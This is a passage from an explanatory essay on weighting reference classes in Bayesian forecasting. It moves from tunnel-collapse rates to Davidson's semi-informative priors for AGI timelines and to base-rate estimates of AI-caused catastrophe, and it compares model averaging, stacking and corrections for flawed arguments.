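When the planners have only the yes-or-no outcomes, they can prevent stacking from choosing a single class by putting a prior on the weights. A Dirichlet prior with all three parameters equal to 2 adds ln w₁ + ln w₂ + ln w₃ to the stacking objective. The most probable weights on the 0.1, 1 and 5 percent classes are then 46, 36 and 18 percent, and the forecast is 1.3 percent. Yao, Pirš and colleagues instead average the weights over their posterior distribution, which generally leaves every class with some weight. With a uniform prior, this gives a forecast of 1.4 percent.

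Both forecasts depend heavily on the prior. Equal weights would give 2.0 percent, and the 70 tunnels have moved the forecast only part of the way down from there. A forecaster with a more varied record could choose the strength of the prior by cross-validation, although Yao, Pirš and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing. Cross-validation would fail here because every tunnel left out stayed up, so it would always select the weakest prior and return to ordinary stacking.

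The other option is to use BMA for this part of the evidence. The likelihood of 70 tunnels without a collapse is (1 − q)⁷⁰, which is 0.93 for the 0.1 percent class, 0.49 for the 1 percent class and 0.03 for the 5 percent class. With equal priors, the weights are 64, 34 and 2 percent, and the forecast is 0.5 percent. Pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+ give the same weights here because the rates are fixed and every outcome is the same.

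The next table also shows what each method would have forecast if one of the 70 tunnels had collapsed.

| Weights | No collapse | One collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| BMA, equal priors | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Stacking with the Dirichlet prior | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Equal | 2.0% | 2.0% |

One collapse multiplies stacking's forecast by 14 and BMA's by a little over three. BMA's forecast depends on the length of the record. After a single tunnel without a collapse, it would still be 2.0 percent, while stacking's would already be 0.1 percent.

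BMA's main weakness, that it eventually puts all the weight on one class, also matters less here. Each tunnel that stays up multiplies the odds of the 0.1 percent class against the 1 percent class by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Starting from even, the odds would reach 20 to 1 after about 330 tunnels without a collapse, and one collapse would then divide them by ten.

But BMA again treats one of the classes as right, and its forecast depends on their prior probabilities. If the planners initially gave the 5 percent class 80 percent of the probability and the others 10 percent each, the forecast would be 1.0 percent instead of 0.5 percent. BMA is also not always better than LOO at detecting small differences. In the beta-blocker trial, the posterior probabilities of the two models were also indecisive. In Vehtari's simulations, the marginal likelihood still favoured the model with no effect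 at some treatment effects large enough that the other methods no longer did.

The planners can also use weights from another source as the prior probabilities in BMA. Suppose scores on graded or analogous cases give the three classes weights of 20, 50 and 30 percent, for a forecast of 2.0 percent. Multiplying these weights by the likelihoods of 0.93, 0.49 and 0.03 and rescaling changes them to 42, 56 and 2 percent, and the forecast falls to 0.7 percent. This is a compromise, because stacking weights are not probabilities that a class is right. The planners also must not count the same tunnels in both steps. When a second record exists, this method is the most sensible default, because it uses the 70 tunnels as evidence against high rates without treating them as proof of the lowest one. Without a second record, the planners should use BMA with prior probabilities they can defend, and report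 the forecast under several sets of them.

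## Weighting reference classes for AI timelines

Someone forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), like the planners with 70 tunnels and no collapse, has a record in which the event has never happened. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and every year since has ended without AGI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to forecast AGI from reference classes and these years without AGI. The foundation Open Philanthropy published it to inform its funding of research on AI risk.

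Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay one. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much time, labour and computing power AI research had used, and whether anyone had built AGI. He intends the answer as a prior, to be combined later with evidence about AI systems themselves.

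### Four classes and a first-year probability

Each reference class says something about the chance that the first year of serious research succeeds, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year probability | How informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
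| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten projects, of which fewer than 0.5 should succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians settle open ones | About 1/170 | Least |

The last column gives Davidson's ratings. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The first class is the most relevant, but all eleven of its examples are successes, so the cautious estimate is far below the optimistic one.

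Davidson looked for a formula to combine the four and did not find one useful. The result is a judged range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess, and a warning that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary with helpful diagrams, gives the best guess as 4 percent. That is actually the forecast for 2036 that a first-year probability of 1/300 produces.)

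Scores could not have replaced the judgement, because none of the four reference classes is a class model yet. Two of them only set an upper limit on the probability. A limit of 1/130 is compatible with both 1/200 and 1/20,000, so it does not give a past project a specific probability to score.

### From a first-year probability to a forecast

The obvious prior on the yearly chance of success is uniform, like the one the planners used for class C, but it makes early success too likely. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which nobody who knew how long ambitious projects take would have accepted in 1956. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the same prior gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

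Davidson keeps the beta distribution and changes its parameters. If the first-year probability is 1/N, the prior contains v imaginary successes, and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v).

With one imaginary success, the chance of getting through the first n years without AGI is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). The chance of AGI within the following m years is then

m / (N − 1 + n + m).

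For a first-year probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is therefore 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent. Under the same formula, 1/300 can be read more naturally as an even chance of success within 299 years.

The number of imaginary successes, v, controls how fast failure lowers the forecast. If the chance starts at 1/100, fifty failed years reduce the next year's chance to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1 and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson considers the drop much too large when v is 0.1 and much too small when v is 10, and mostly uses 1.

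The starting date matters less if each year counts in proportion to its economic growth. Humans have been trying to save themselves work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC. Technology hardly changed in most of the years since then, so they were not equally good opportunities to build AGI. Weighting them by growth lowers the forecast from 4.2 percent to 2.7 percent, while counting every year equally as a failure would lower it to 0.2 percent.

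The first-year probability affects the forecast most, and it is also the input with the weakest evidence. The forecast for 2036 is 12 percent with a first-year probability of 1/50, 8.9 percent with 1/100, 1.5 percent with 1/1,000 and 0.5 percent with 1/3,000.

Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total labour spent on AI research, rather than as a calendar year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for the number of American researchers in all fields, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 16 years to 2036 become about 40 and the 64 failures become about 159, which raises the forecast to 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent.

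A third version counts 1 percent increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. Its central forecast is 15 percent, because computing power was growing even faster. Some variants start counting only once machines reached a level of computation comparable to a human brain's, so they include very few failures.

### What 64 years without AGI do to the weights

Davidson is unsure which first-year probability and which kind of trial to use, so he puts a prior weight on each candidate and updates the weights on the absence of AGI so far. This is Bayesian model averaging, although Davidson calls it updating a hyperprior. The weights apply to the candidate rates, not to the four reference classes that helped him choose those rates.

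In the simplest example, the rates 1/100 and 1/1,000 have equal weights in 1956. The probability of 64 years without AGI is 99/163, or 61 percent, under the first rate and 999/1,063, or 94 percent, under the second. Bayes' rule therefore changes the weights to 39 and 61 percent. The two rates give probabilities of 8.9 and 1.5 percent for AGI by 2036, so the weighted average is 4.4 percent.

The other weighting methods can use the same record. Pseudo-BMA predicts each year from the other 63. The leave-one-out (LOO) scores are 64 ln(162/163), or −0.39, for the higher rate and 64 ln(1,062/1,063), or −0.06, for the lower.

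| Method | Weight on 1/100 | Weight on 1/1,000 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 50% | 50% | 5.2% |
| Pseudo-BMA | 42% | 58% | 4.6% |
| BMA | 39% | 61% | 4.4% |
| Stacking | 0% | 100% | 1.5% |

Stacking selects the lowest candidate rate, as it did for tunnel collapses. Adding a third candidate of 1/10,000 would lower stacking's forecast to 0.16 percent, even with no new evidence. Adding the same candidate to BMA with an equal share of the prior would lower BMA's forecast only to 2.7 percent.

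Pseudo-BMA nearly agrees with BMA here, but it would not if the record were much longer. As failures accumulate, the two rates' LOO scores approach the same limit. After 10,000 years without AGI, pseudo-BMA would give 1/100 a weight of 48 percent and 1/1,000 a weight of 52 percent, while BMA would give them 10 and 90 percent. BMA is the better method for this kind of evidence, because after that many failures 1/100 should no longer seem about as good a guess as 1/1,000.

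The failures so far are still weak evidence. They favour 1/1,000 over 1/100 by a factor of only 1.5, and they barely distinguish 1/1,000 from 1/10,000. They do count against very high rates. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weights, the weight on 1/10 falls from 33 to 7 percent, and the forecast is 5.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent under fixed weights.

The same thing happens when the models count different kinds of trial. Davidson pairs calendar years at 1/300 with an aggressive version of the computing-power model. The aggressive version gave AGI a good chance of arriving before 2020, so its weight falls from 50 to 23 percent and the combined forecast falls from 13 to 8.3 percent. If the computing-power model starts counting trials late, its weight instead rises slightly, to 55 percent, because there has been little time for its predictions to fail.

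Davidson's central estimate starts with 30 percent on each kind of trial and 10 percent on AGI being impossible. After the update, it gives AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give chances of 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, the two-rate example has 70 failures and ten years left, and its forecast for 2036 falls from 4.4 to 2.7 percent. Nearly all of the fall comes from having six fewer years left, because the weight on 1/100 drops by less than one percentage point.

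### Why fixed weights are inconsistent

Davidson decided, using the example of a red button, that leaving the weights at 50 and 50 leads to contradictions.

Alex thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the button is broken and never makes a sound, and a 50 percent chance that each press makes a sound with probability one half. The first press has a 25 percent chance of making a sound. If Alex never changes the weights, the second and third presses each have the same chance, and the chance of hearing at least one sound in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. That is higher than the 50 percent chance Alex gives the button of working at all, so a bookmaker could sell Alex a set of bets that lose money whatever happens.

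Alex can remove the contradiction by using Bayes' rule to update the weights after each press. After one silent press, the weight on "broken" rises to two-thirds and the chance of a sound on the next press falls to one in six. Computed this way, the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 44 percent, which matches the average of the two theories' answers for all three presses.

The gap is smaller for AGI. With fixed equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1,000, someone in 1956 who averaged the two forecasts for the next 80 years would give AGI a 26 percent chance by 2036. Averaging the forecasts separately for each year and multiplying the results would give 28 percent.

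A mixture with fixed weights can still be coherent if a new coin toss decides each year which rate applies, as in Minka's distinction between combining models and choosing one. That may describe a hundred tunnels with different soils and contractors, but it fits AGI poorly, because the difficulty of building AGI isn't redrawn each year. If the forecaster is unsure about a single fact, each failure is evidence about that fact, so the weights have to change.

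### A candidate for "AGI is impossible"

Under all the rates above, AGI eventually arrives if people keep trying. Davidson therefore adds a candidate that gives AGI a probability of zero in every year, like the "never" class for tunnel collapses.

Suppose this candidate starts with 20 percent of the weight and a single rate has the rest.

| First-year probability of the other candidate | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
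|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |

In the last row, someone who was more optimistic in 1956 ends up less optimistic about 2036, because a first-year probability of 1/10 makes 64 failures so surprising that impossibility becomes the best explanation. With the uniform prior, which starts at one half, the weight on "impossible" reaches 94 percent and the forecast falls to 1.1 percent. Davidson takes these large shifts as a reason to prefer first-year probabilities below 1/20.

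BMA's answer depends on the starting weight given to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and the record of failures cannot justify that weight. Davidson uses only 10 percent in the central estimate because most relevant experts think AGI is feasible and human brains show that a physical system can be generally intelligent. The hypothesis that alchemy cannot turn lead into gold would deserve a much higher starting weight.

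### Is AI research a series of trials?

The model's most obvious flaw is that it makes AGI most likely to arrive in the first year. Research builds on earlier research, so AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach "useless", doubting that a "first trial" is clearly defined or that its probability is informative about later trials.

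Davidson has three replies. The first is to start the count later, at a date when success had become conceivable. This helps a little, but the chance of success would have risen gradually rather than jumping in a single year.

The second is to model the steps. In one variant, AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own beta prior, and arrives when all are complete. Davidson holds the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed, so only the timing changes. The forecast for 2036 then rises from 4.2 percent with one task to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because probability shifts from the early years to later ones. A variant in which the steps must come in order gives similar results after about fifty years.

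These variants agree with the simple model because they assume nothing about how many steps were complete in 2020, so only one might have been left. A forecaster who knows that several remain would get a much lower probability. Suppose each remaining step had an even chance of being completed in its first year and has gone 64 years without success. With one step left, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20 percent, but with three it is 0.8 percent. So the reply holds only for someone who has no idea how far research has got. Davidson assumed this, but it no longer describes many people who make these forecasts.

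The third reply is that the trials are unnecessary. The model is in effect a probability distribution over how many years AGI will take, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions, chosen with the same views about difficulty, would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. For example, a distribution in which failures don't change the estimated chance of success gives 5.2 percent instead of 4.2. Davidson admits that the general argument is not conclusive.

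This answers much of the LessWrong objection. Someone who rejects the idea of a first trial still has to judge whether, from 1956, the median time to AGI looked more like 100 years or 1,000, and that choice matters far more than the shape of the curve. This approach also solves a technical problem with the uniform prior, which gives AGI a 91 percent chance within ten years if a trial is a year, but 99 percent if a trial is a month. A forecaster who starts from a judgement about, say, the first twenty years and works back to the trial probability gets nearly the same forecast with either unit.

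Another weakness, which is harder to fix, is that slightly changing the definition of AGI would probably not change anyone's judgement of the first-year probability, even though it could move the date of its arrival by years.

### Setting the initial weights from other technologies

The 64 failures can update the weights on the rates but cannot supply the initial weights, which could come from another record. Davidson suggests that future research collect technologies that people in 1920 expected to be a big deal in the twentieth century and check whether the method would have been well calibrated on them. The report does not include this test.

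A forecaster could go one step further and use that record to set weights, in two steps.

1. Write each class as a class model that gives every past research goal a probability of success by a certain date. Score the models on goals whose outcomes are known, leaving AGI out, and choose the weights by stacking, with a prior on the weights if the record is short.
2. Treat those weights as prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule on the years without AGI.

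In an invented record of 50 goals, researchers reached 12 within 50 years. A first-year probability of 1/100 gives each goal a 50/149, or 34 percent, chance of being reached in that time, and 1/1,000 gives it a 50/1,049, or 5 percent, chance. The best mixture matches the observed 24 percent, so stacking gives 1/100 a weight of 67 percent and 1/1,000 a weight of 33 percent.

The second step multiplies these weights by the respective chances of no AGI through 2020, 61 and 94 percent. The new weights are 57 and 43 percent, and the forecast for 2036 is 5.7 percent. With no AGI through 2026, the forecast falls to 3.5 percent.

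Each step uses the method that suits it. If the forecaster used BMA in the first step, the 50 goals would favour 1/100 by about 17,000 to 1, leaving the lower rate with almost no weight before the second step. But a population in which 24 percent of goals succeed looks like a mixture of easier and harder ones. Using stacking in the second step would be worse still, because it would discard the first step's results.

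The two steps also fit together fairly naturally, because a mixture weight can be read as an estimate of how often a new case will behave as each model predicts. If about two-thirds of ambitious goals behave like the easier kind, then two-thirds is a sensible prior probability that AGI will too, and we can update it on the years of failure so far. This reading is only approximate, because real goals don't come in exactly two kinds.

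If researchers had reached 6 of the 50 goals instead of 12, the forecast for 2036 would be 2.8 percent instead of 5.7. That is a far larger change than 64 years without AGI made, so the forecast depends heavily on how the list of goals is compiled. The list needs to include goals that nobody reached, which histories of technology tend to leave out. The goals should also come from what people wrote at the time, because goals chosen in hindsight will favour the ones that now look reasonable.

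As with the tunnels, the classes would contribute more if their forecasts differed between goals. One model might use the size of the research field and another the expected effect on society, and the record would show which better identified the goals that succeeded. The forecaster must also leave AGI's own failures out of the first step, because they enter in the second. Davidson likewise says the hyperprior's initial weights should ignore what happened after 1956.

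### Current forecasts and the evidence this prior leaves out

People who work on AI now give much shorter timelines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. If 2026 ends without AGI, the two-rate example puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at about 0.6 percent.

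The two numbers use different definitions of AGI. Legg defines minimal AGI as able to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years later. Davidson's definition, which refers to "any human", is much closer to full AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow by about 2034 on Legg's schedule, so the disagreement about 2036 is still very large.

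Other forecasts vary in the same way. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"; Lee, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. In June 2026, the LEAP panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a human. This definition is looser than Davidson's, which allows no extra cost and covers virtually every cognitive task.

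Davidson's prior deliberately excludes nearly all the evidence behind recent forecasts of short timelines. It leaves out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, estimates of how much of the work remains, researchers' own predictions and economic trends. Davidson notes that such a prior is not worth forming when the excluded evidence is reliable and informative enough. For example, predicting the next iPhone's release does not require a reference class if the company has announced the date.

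Bayes' rule shows how strong the missing evidence would have to be. To move from 2.7 to 50 percent for AGI by 2036, a forecaster must think that the evidence is about 36 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as it is otherwise. That is a demanding ratio, but not an absurd one after the last two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that AI systems scored 94 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most, had been 32 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem the same month, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. (So the rate of 1 in 170 a year no longer describes mathematical conjectures either.)

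In Davidson's model, every year without AGI lowers the forecast a little, even if AI systems improve enormously that year. This is correct for someone who has been in isolation since 1956, but for anyone who has followed the field, the prior is now mainly useful for checking how much a forecast has to rely on recent evidence.

### How other timeline models set their weights

Forecasters in this field normally choose weights by judgement. In 2020, the year before Davidson's report, Ajeya Cotra estimated for Open Philanthropy how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system (reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*). Cotra compared the training with several biological quantities, ranging from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation performed by all animal nervous systems during evolution. These anchors are many orders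 of magnitude apart, so the forecast depended heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052.

Forecasters sometimes don't state their weights. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, based a widely read forecast on nine sources, six of which were Open Philanthropy analyses. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* argues that he should have stated how much weight each source received. The criticism is fair, because sources from one organisation may share assumptions, and without the weights a reader can't tell how often the forecast counts the same assumption.

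More recent models rely on trends in AI itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model originally estimated the computing power needed for an automated coder from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. They now have two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

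Lifland and colleagues call the speed-up method their favourite. They object to the original method because nobody knows what task length an automated coder would need, and because people disagree about how the trend will bend. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about the methods, not scores of predictive fit. Davidson also relied on judgement when he weighted the three kinds of trial equally, because two considerations seemed about equally persuasive.

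A scored record of AI predictions is becoming available. The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions each year, and Lee notes that last year's ten predictions included two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But a log score requires probabilities, and a plain prediction of "AGI 2027" does not include one.

Todd's comparison covers more forecasters. Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, which earns a log score of −2.66. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey did not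 expect this until about 2054.

This ranking is a poor basis for giving the company leaders most of the weight, because the questions are far from independent. A big reason Todd's own early forecasts were too low is that he doubted the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, and anyone who had expected it to was likely to do well on several questions at once. If the trend had slowed, the company leaders would probably have come last. For choosing weights, the 18 months are therefore closer to one case than to a dozen, like the tunnels whose contractor went bankrupt.

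The record also covers only benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, so it is a proxy for AGI. It is good evidence for giving less weight to models that predict a return to the slower pre-2024 pace of progress. It provides little evidence on whether a first-year probability of 1/100 is better than 1/1,000. To test that, somebody would still have to compile the list of old research goals.

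## Weighting reference classes for AI catastrophe

Davidson's first-year probabilities for AGI ranged from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Base rates for AI catastrophe vary far more across the reference classes people have proposed, from practically zero to more than 50 percent. Most of these estimates concern human extinction, so "catastrophe" means extinction here unless a source defines it differently.

### The classes people have proposed

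Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compiled the fullest list of reference classes. One class consists of past inventions that people might reasonably have expected to end humanity. None of them did, so Freitas-Groff starts from a beta prior with both parameters equal to one half. After n harmless inventions, the next one has a 1/(2n + 2) chance of ending humanity. Counting ten broad categories of threatening invention gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent. Counting about 90 separate inventions instead gives 0.5 percent, and a uniform prior on the ten categories would give 8.3 percent. Because the class contains no extinctions, the estimate depends on the prior and on what counts as one invention. Freitas-Groff suggests treating these figures as upper bounds.

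Others use the same history to argue for a low estimate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post on Jacob Steinhardt's blog, argues that the presence of a new technology alone can't raise the risk far above the historical rate, because many technologies have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe by the post's definition.

Ryan Briggs proposed failed predictions of doom as a different reference class. People have often predicted the end of the world, usually by gods, and have always been wrong. *Memetic Judo #1* calls this kind of argument technically valid but weak. Its strength depends on which predictions belong in the class. With Freitas-Groff's prior, the next prophecy would have a 1 in 2,002 chance of coming true after a thousand failures, but a 1 in 22 chance after ten. Someone who counts only fears about technology will find few early examples. Palladium's *The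 Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds none in the early Industrial Revolution. Even Benjamin Franklin, who foresaw air war when he watched a balloon, hoped the invention would persuade kings to give up fighting.

Briggs also thinks the AI story closely resembles a messianic prophecy. But in a discussion of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Briggs relays another explanation for the resemblance, that the danger may be real but so strange that people describe it with stories they already know.

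The most alarming class is species that met a more capable one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humans could end up in the same position with respect to machines. Freitas-Groff turns this comparison into a rate. About half of all very large animal species died out after humans arrived. The other seven great ape species caused no known extinctions, so the average across great apes is 6.25 percent, and the average across all 450 or so primates is 0.11 percent. These figures all come from the same extinctions and differ only in which animals count as examples of a newly intelligent species.

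Another class is disasters with heavy-tailed losses, where a few events cause a large share of the deaths. It could include wars, epidemics and industrial accidents. Freitas-Groff includes biological attacks, using a power law that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie fitted to the number of deaths. Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths gives a chance of about 1 in 11,000 that a wartime biological attack would kill everyone. With six such attacks in 200 years, the yearly risk is about 1 in 380,000.

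The next table gives Freitas-Groff's figures for a 50-year period. The known extinction threats include the biological attacks, asteroids, exploding stars and several other dangers.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a more capable one | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening past inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious product defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
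| Deaths from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

(The 58.5 percent is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years. Freitas-Groff does not find product defects very informative.)

Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement, giving the most to displaced species and the next most to known extinction threats. The combined 50-year risk is 3.8 percent as an ordinary weighted average and 0.03 percent as a geometric mean of the odds. A geometric mean gives very low estimates much more influence. A single zero would make the result zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate. The mixtures in the earlier examples are all ordinary averages, which the highest estimates tend to dominate.

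As with Davidson's classes, scores could not have replaced these judgements, because the classes are not yet class models. The species class covers animals and the defect class covers cars and drugs, so someone would first have to turn each into a model that forecasts the same quantity, such as how many people a new technology will kill.

People who forecast AI catastrophe directly also disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6 percent chance by 2100, compared with 1 percent for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least 10 percent of humans within five years, the medians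 were 20 percent for experts and 9 percent for superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap was especially wide for AI and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Spread evenly over the years, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. The superforecasters also gave only a 2.3 percent chance to an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025, so that forecast has a log score of −3.77. This is a reason to trust their timelines less, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous a capable AI would be.

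### Two rates and 70 quiet years

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two reference classes, one with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and the other with 1 in 100. AI research has gone 70 years without a catastrophe. The probability of this is 0.9999⁷⁰, or 99.3 percent, under the lower rate and 0.99⁷⁰, or 49.5 percent, under the higher one. This record therefore only halves the odds on the higher rate, from even to about 1 to 2.

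The BMA weights are 66.7 percent on the lower rate and 33.3 percent on the higher one. The forecast for the next year is

0.667 × 1/10,000 + 0.333 × 1/100 ≈ 0.0034,

or about 1 in 295. Stacking gives all the weight to the lower rate, as it always does when no event has occurred, and forecasts 1 in 10,000. Over the next 50 years, BMA gives a 13 percent chance of catastrophe and stacking gives 0.5 percent.

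The 1 in 100 class supplies 98 percent of the BMA figure. If the forecaster replaced the other class's 1 in 10,000 with zero, the result would fall only to 1 in 302. So there is little point in studying whether the 1 in 10,000 rate is accurate. The result depends mainly on the weight given to the 1 in 100 class, and most of that weight comes from the prior.

| Prior weight on 1 in 100 | Weight after 70 years | BMA forecast | Share of forecast from this class |
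|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 1 in 122 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 33% | 1 in 295 | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1 in 1,600 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 6,700 | 33% |

If two people start with 90 and 1 percent weight on the 1 in 100 class, their forecasts still differ by a factor of 55 after they see the same 70 years. Waiting would settle the disagreement very slowly. Starting from equal weights, it would take about 460 years without a catastrophe for that class's share of the forecast to fall to half.

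Real reference classes can be further apart than this. Freitas-Groff's averages work out at about 1 in 700 a year for displaced species and 1 in 900,000 a year for known extinction threats. An equally weighted mixture of the two is almost exactly half the species rate, because the rate for known threats is too small to affect it much.

### When no listed class fits

BMA also assumes that one of the listed classes is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a similar assumption is dangerous when a calculated risk is very low. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

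P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. The reader's estimate of the risk should therefore be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

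A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that put an upper bound of about 2 in a billion on the yearly risk of one kind of disaster. The analysis has around 30 steps, so even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

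One objection is that an unknown flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is generally true, but say that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. Another objection is that no argument could rule out a flaw. They accept this too, but reply that independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the chance of a flaw undermining it, because all the arguments would have to fail.

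Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, of modelling and of background theory. They illustrate a failure of theory with Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin worked from the Earth's temperature and how rocks conduct heat, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the planet. He therefore could not have included radioactivity among his candidate explanations, even with a small weight. AI catastrophe could also have a cause that resembles neither displaced species nor past inventions. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* gives a general reason to expect surprises, since extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent.

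A forecaster can apply the same formula by reserving some probability for the case that no listed class fits. If someone who has only the 1 in 10,000 class reserves 10 percent and guesses a yearly risk of 1 in 100 for that case, the forecast rises to about 1 in 900. Most of that risk comes from the guess, which stands in for P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part of their formula to estimate.

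A more cautious choice is to spread the unlisted rate evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to one in ten. The average rate starts at 1 in 115 and falls to about 1 in 640 after 70 quiet years, because those years count heavily against the highest rates. With 10 percent of the prior on this option, the forecaster's overall figure is 1 in 4,600, about twice the listed class's rate. For someone who began with both listed classes, the forecast would change only from 1 in 295 to 1 in 312. This fits Ord and colleagues' point that the correction matters mostly for very low estimates.

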